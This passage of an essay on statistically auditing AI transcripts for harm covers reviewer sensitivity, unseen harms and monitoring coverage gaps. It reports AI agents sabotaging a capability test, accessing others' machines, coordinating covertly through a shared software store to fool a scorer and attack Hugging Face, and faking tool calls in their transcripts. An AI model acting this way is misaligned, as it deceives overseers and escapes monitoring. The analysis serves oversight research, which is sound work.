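All of these methods require someone to decide which transcripts are harmful. This is easy for some harms. For example, if an agent copies a company's secret files to a public server, the developer can check the server. It is much harder to decide whether behavior is misaligned, because that often depends on what the model knew or intended, which a transcript may not show.

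Suppose an agent is writing a test for dangerous capabilities, and its code contains a small bug that makes every model score too low. If the agent's written reasoning includes a plan to keep the scores under the danger threshold, almost everyone would call this sabotage. Without that reasoning, the same code could be an ordinary mistake, and experts may disagree about whether a reviewer who passed it missed sabotage or only a bug.

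This ambiguity causes particular trouble when a red team tries to measure sensitivity by searching for harmful transcripts that the reviewer passes. The easiest way to get a transcript past the reviewer is to remove the incriminating reasoning, but this also removes the evidence that made the transcript a clear case of misalignment. The red team ends up with transcripts that the reviewer passed but that experts cannot agree were harmful. It can avoid this by defining success as a concrete outcome, such as secret files on a public server, but then it measures sensitivity only to an outcome that someone has named in advance.

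Experts can also disagree about how serious a miss is. In one replayed case that OpenAI's safeguards missed and the company rated as low severity, the long-running model detected that a resource had disappeared and began logging in to the same user's other running machines. It also tried and failed to enter other employees' machines, for no good reason. A security team might well consider that a serious miss.

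Sometimes it is unclear whether a reviewer has found the problem. In one conversation that Sheahan describes, a user wanted to make a girl cry, and the assistant suggested increasingly aggressive ways to do it. The search picked out the conversation because the user was becoming anxious about getting a reply. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, however, the main concern in this case is protecting the girl. If a reviewer flagged the conversation only for its effect on the user, a strict scorer could count the main harm as missed. A developer that counts any flag on a harmful transcript as a success will measure a higher sensitivity than one that also requires the right explanation.

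These choices can change the result more than sampling error does. Suppose a first review finds 60 harms in 10,000 transcripts, and two experts then reread a random 5% of the transcripts it passed. One expert finds ten missed harms, and the other accepts only three of them. The estimated number of misses is 200 by the first expert's standard and 60 by the second's, so the estimated sensitivity is either 23% or 50%. The developer can at least prevent the reviewer from influencing the experts by having them judge transcripts before they learn which ones it flagged. It can then publish both figures, since an average would hide the experts' disagreement about what the audit is supposed to find.

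The standard for judging unnamed harms is likely to change. If reviewers and experts in March both saw nothing wrong with a chatbot that encouraged people to cut off a relative, a sensitivity test that month would have scored the reviewers as correct. If experts recognized the harm by September, the same transcripts would then count as misses.

The methods are therefore better for detecting a poor reviewer than for confirming a good one. If a reviewer flags only 30% of harms that people described after its training, there is little reason to think it does better on harms that are still undiscovered, and the developer should not claim a limit below 10 in 10,000 after 10,000 clean transcripts. If it flags 95%, the corresponding limit is 3.2 in 10,000, but only if the undiscovered harms are as easy to recognize as the ones people have since found. Planted transcripts, auditing games and a careful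 second look can give reasons to lower the estimate of sensitivity, but they cannot show that this condition holds.

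## Harms that a sampled transcript does not show

A reviewer who catches every planted problem can still pass a harmful transcript, because the evidence of harm may be outside the transcript. When Claude Opus 4.6 called the "git log" command routine, it failed to recognize a problem visible in the transcript, which a better reviewer could have flagged. But even a perfect reviewer would miss some harms. A wrong answer can look exactly like a right one, harm can be spread over many transcripts or occur after the last message, and some transcripts never enter the sampling frame. The developer needs other evidence to detect these harms.

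### Wrong answers that look like right ones

Apple builds a small language model into its devices and lets outside developers use it in their apps. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) collected 3,019 short answers that this model gave with high stated confidence, of which 858 were right and 2,161 were wrong. They then trained classifiers to tell the wrong answers from the right ones using 15 features that a user could see, such as length, readability, hedging and stated confidence.

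The classifiers did only slightly better than guessing. Their score is the probability that they rank a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Two types of classifier scored 0.548 and 0.566 on Apple's model. The scores on three other models of similar size were 0.542 for Gemma, 0.591 for Llama and 0.641 for Ministral. Gemma's score is slightly lower than those for Apple's model, although Pandey and colleagues write that the errors of Apple's model are harder to detect than those of any model they compared it with. The confidence reported by Apple's model averaged 98.8 out of 100 and did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

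A reader who knows the answer can still see the error. Most of these were trivia and exam questions, so a reviewer could look up the answers. A reviewer can't do that when only the user has the facts. If a model summarizes a contract and the developer stores the summary but not the contract, no reader can tell whether the summary leaves out a penalty clause. The simplest remedy is to store everything the model was given and let reviewers consult outside sources.

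Another remedy is to ask the model the same question again. Pandey and colleagues generated five answers to each question and withheld the answer when the five disagreed. On 103 factual questions, the model had given 59 wrong answers, and only five wrong answers passed this check. Used in an audit, the check would have flagged about 54 of the 59 wrong answers, but also about 20 of the 44 right ones, leaving the second reader a lot to look up. It also can't catch an error that the model makes every time, and it is much harder to repeat the work of an agent that has changed files or accounts.

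### Harm spread over many transcripts

Suppose people ask an assistant to compare two election candidates, and it describes the same one more warmly in 53% of its answers. Each answer is acceptable on its own, so reviewers are right to pass it. But over a million such conversations, that candidate gets the warmer description 30,000 more times than if the assistant favored each candidate half the time.

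The developer can find this tilt by counting across transcripts. In 10,000 of these comparisons, the margin of error is about one percentage point, so 53% would stand out. But if only 1% of traffic concerns the election, a random sample of 10,000 transcripts contains about 100 comparisons, and the margin grows to ten points. The developer would have to sample election conversations separately, or swap the candidates' names in real prompts and see whether the answers change. Either way, it must first suspect a political tilt, and the same sample could contain another tilt that nobody thought to count.

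Dependence on a chatbot can also build up over many conversations in which every reply is kind and sensible. A user might begin by asking for advice on a difficult email and, six months later, consult the chatbot before every decision and see few friends. Williams and colleagues measured how often models encouraged emotional dependence, but their graders labeled only the assistant's final turn in each conversation. Their measurement would therefore miss a change over months of separate conversations unless a single reply revealed it.

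AI agents may deliberately link their actions across transcripts. Anthropic's risk report on Claude Mythos Preview considers a misaligned model that takes small actions in one context to make something more consequential possible later. Alexa Pan, in her argument about clean assessments, describes a related test in which Anthropic trained a model to put flaws into code, but only after the model had worked in several contexts that shared one memory file. Anthropic had not trained the model to hide this behavior or avoid mentioning it, but its alignment audit still missed it. Its audits had detected the misaligned models in all earlier exercises of this kind.

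Anthropic explains that its assessment may miss behavior that rarely or never occurs under the conditions of the audit or of its internal trial use. A random sample of real traffic could include the flawed code if customers used shared memory files in this way. But a reviewer who saw only that session might take the flaw for an ordinary bug. Someone would have to compare sessions with and without the memory file to learn that the flaw depended on it.

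### The Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face involved coordination on a much larger scale. OpenAI was running a hacking evaluation with tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep apart. Some of them found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared software store. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked so that they could fool it.

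A random audit of these runs might well have discovered the message board, because agents discussed it openly in their reasoning. If there were 30,000 agents in all, a random sample of 75 transcripts would have had about a 95% chance of including at least one of the 1,200. But a single transcript could not show how the agents had divided the work. In a random sample of 30 runs, METR found nine agents whose assignments could be traced to one coordinating agent. Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to collect information for the others. A reader would need the other agents' transcripts to see what such a failure had achieved.

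Most transcripts also lacked some of the agent's activity. METR drew 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and tried to find the action that produced each one. From this, it estimated that its data covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. About 7% of transcripts contained at least one faked tool call, where the command on record was not the one that had run. The fakes METR found were small tests and easy to spot, but it could not rule out subtler ones.

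An agent could alter its transcript well enough to deceive even a perfect reader. The remedy is to compare the transcript with records that the agent cannot edit. Diario TI reports that in the last stage of OpenAI's monitoring of sensitive work, an automated investigation now checks the transcript against network logs and other system data.

### Sampling users, projects and groups of agents

If a harm is visible only across transcripts, the developer has to sample units larger than a single transcript. To detect users' growing dependence, it can draw users at random and read each one's conversations over several months. For a coding agent, it can draw projects and read every session from each. If agents share a memory file, a message channel or a computer, the developer can treat them as a group, draw groups, and read all the transcripts from each group together.

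The drawback is a much smaller number of independent units. The figures in the table hold if the developer can read 10,000 transcripts, the reviewers are perfect, and they find no harm in any unit.

| Unit sampled | Transcripts per unit | Units read | Upper bound on harmful units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 1 | 10,000 | 0.03% of transcripts |
| Project | 20 | 500 | 0.6% of projects |
| User | 50 | 200 | 1.5% of users |
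| Linked group of agents | 1,000 | 10 | 26% of groups |

To bring the limit for users down to 0.03%, the developer would have to read the full histories of 10,000 users, which total 500,000 conversations. It could instead read three conversations from each user, spaced over six months. Reading 10,000 conversations would then cover about 3,300 users and give a limit of 0.09%, if three conversations are enough to reveal the change.

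If a developer draws a random transcript and then reads the rest of that user's history, someone with 300 conversations is 100 times as likely to be selected as someone with three. This may help in studying dependence, which probably affects heavy users most, but the developer has to weight the results before using them to estimate how common a harm is among all users.

It can be unclear where one group of agents ends and another begins. The agents in the July incident were working on many different tasks, and a developer might have counted each task as a separate group. But once the agents shared a message board, they were in effect one group. If everything a company runs is linked in this way, it has only one group to examine, and finding no harm in that group would still leave an upper bound of 95% on the share of harmful groups.

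Reading a whole group of transcripts is also hard. METR had about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long. It used roughly $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI over six days and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents. METR considered these agents often unreliable and found that they tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. Length can also lower a monitor's sensitivity. When Anthropic put 200,000 tokens of harmless text before its test cases, one version of its monitor flagged 81% of them. With 400,000 tokens, it flagged 77%. A version that reasoned before answering stayed at 87%, which suggests that better reviewers can avoid at least some of this loss.

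### Harm after the conversation ends

Some harms happen only after the transcript ends. An agent might write a script that deletes backups older than 30 days. The script passes its tests and works for months, until the company switches to making a backup every six weeks and the script deletes the only one it has. Or a chatbot might recommend a herbal supplement to a user who takes a blood thinner but has not mentioned it. The user thanks the chatbot, buys the supplement and has a dangerous bleed at home. In Sheahan's example of the Excel macro, the data loss appears in the transcript only because the user came back to report it.

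A skilled reader could call both cases risky. The script should perhaps have kept a minimum number of backups, and the chatbot should have asked about other medicines. But much advice carries some risk, and the transcript doesn't show which advice led to harm.

The developer can look for harms that appear after a session ends by following up a random sample of sessions. Suppose it draws 1,000 coding sessions from March and checks in June whether anyone has had to remove the code or traced an outage to it. If it finds no such case, the upper bound on the share of sessions that led to a known failure within three months is 0.3%. This bound does not cover failures that take longer to appear. If only a fifth of all eventual failures appear within three months, the check has a sensitivity of 0.2, and the upper bound on eventual failures is 1.5%. The developer can repeat the check after a year,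 but by then it will probably have replaced the model.

Following up advice is harder because the developer has to ask people what happened. If it contacts 1,000 users and 600 answer, all without any harm, the upper limit on the rate of harm is 0.5% for the kind of user who answers. People who were badly hurt may be less likely to reply, and some users will reasonably object to questions about a medical conversation. Some people who took the supplement would also have fallen ill anyway, so the developer needs a comparison group before it can attribute an illness to the advice.

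### Traffic outside the sampling frame

Williams and colleagues' sampling frame for their main study excluded whole categories of traffic, including temporary chats, enterprise accounts and the API, which other companies use to build products on the models. It also covered only the "Thinking" versions of the GPT-5 models. There were good reasons for these exclusions, including privacy, but the excluded traffic probably differs from the rest. For example, people may choose a temporary chat because the subject is sensitive, and a company that uses the API can give the model instructions that no ChatGPT user would see.

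The Hugging Face incident took place entirely outside such a sampling frame. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes it mainly to a research model used only internally. Diario TI reports that the incident began in cybersecurity evaluations where OpenAI's misalignment monitors were not running. OpenAI's technical report on the incident states that the company's production guardrails would have detected the agents' behavior as unsafe, though this is OpenAI's own judgment, made afterwards. If it is right, the problem was coverage, since guardrails that could have detected the behavior were not applied to it.

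Other developers have had similar gaps. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report describes a case in which agents with access to sensitive resources were not monitored, according to a summary by the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*. According to Diario TI, the version of OpenAI's expanded monitoring for outside customers covers tool use through one of the company's programming interfaces but not another, and the monitor may have less context when the company has promised not to retain a customer's data. If a model runs entirely on a phone, as Apple's does, its developer may have no transcripts to sample.

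A small gap has a large effect on a limit that is meant to cover all traffic. Let u be the share of traffic outside the frame and B the upper bound inside it. In the worst case, every transcript outside the frame is harmful, so

overall limit = (1 − u) × B + u

If B is 0.03% and u is 5%, the limit is 0.95 × 0.03% + 5%, or 5.03%. Reading more transcripts inside the frame barely lowers it, because even a perfect audit of the other 95% would leave a limit of 5%. The same formula applies to users who do not answer a follow-up. If 400 of 1,000 users do not answer, the limit rises from 0.5% to 40.3%.

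A developer can lower the limit by making an assumption about the unseen traffic, since nobody expects every unseen transcript to be harmful. The table shows the result for B = 0.03%.

| Share of traffic outside the frame | Harm no more common outside | Harm at most ten times B outside | No assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.03% | 0.0303% | 0.13% |
| 1% | 0.03% | 0.033% | 1.03% |
| 5% | 0.03% | 0.044% | 5.03% |
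| 20% | 0.03% | 0.084% | 20.02% |

The sample cannot show which column is right. Assuming that harm is equally common outside the frame is most reasonable when the gap has nothing to do with how the model behaves, as when a server loses a random day of logs. It is less reasonable if the model can tell which traffic is unmonitored. In the Mythos Preview report, Anthropic acknowledged that its monitoring missed some agent traffic in ways that a sufficiently aware model could in principle predict, and that there were simple ways to disable it. The company thought the model was unlikely to exploit these weaknesses competently, so it treated the missing coverage as similar to a fixed loss of sensitivity, which is close to assuming equal harm outside the frame. That may well have been right, but it is a judgment about the model's abilities and intentions, which are part of what an audit is supposed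 to check.

The developer can also reduce u by adding traffic to the sampling frame. For instance, it could let reviewers read enterprise conversations under the customer's supervision, or extend monitoring to internal tests. It should state the size of any remaining gap next to the bound.

### What other evidence adds

A defender of the audit could reply that developers also have security alerts, incident reports, tests before release and monitoring during training, which can catch harms that a sampled transcript does not show. The shared-memory exercise supports this reply. Anthropic's alignment audit missed the model, but its monitoring detected the harmful behavior, and its tools for checking training data found the data that had produced it.

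In the Hugging Face incident, other evidence was available, but OpenAI did not act on it in time. On June 27, a security tool alerted staff to unusual network activity. They traced it to agents that were using the software store as a message board, and decided not to stop the evaluation. After another alert on July 5, OpenAI took the store offline and made repairs, then resumed its hacking evaluations on July 7. The attack on Hugging Face's systems followed within days. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion.

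Pre-release tests can also miss problems that later prove important. After its models had broken into real computer systems, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release auditing had not revealed misalignment this severe.

These sources are valuable because a single alert can reveal a harm that the sample would never contain. But as with a clean assessment of a whole model, finding nothing supports a limit only if the developer knows how sensitive the source is, and it usually doesn't. Clean tests and an absence of alerts can reasonably make the developer more confident, but they don't provide a number to use in place of u.

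Follow-up studies and samples of users do give limits on harm, because the developer draws their cases at random. The developer can combine some of these limits by converting them to numbers of people. Suppose a service has 20,000 users and a million conversations a month. A limit of 0.03% of conversations allows up to 300 harmful ones, which could affect up to 300 people. A limit of 1.5% of users allows up to another 300 people with a harm visible only in their full history. Together, the limits allow up to 600 affected people, with at least 90% confidence that both limits hold.

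That total covers only harms that show up in a single conversation or in one user's history. It leaves out a slight political tilt, a flaw that depends on a shared memory file, and an injury that nobody reported. The developer could add a study for each of these, but only after someone thinks of it. With an open-ended question, the developer doesn't have to list harms in advance, but still has to list the places where evidence of harm might be. For example, a plan for sampling conversations would probably not have included a software store before agents began leaving each other messages in one.
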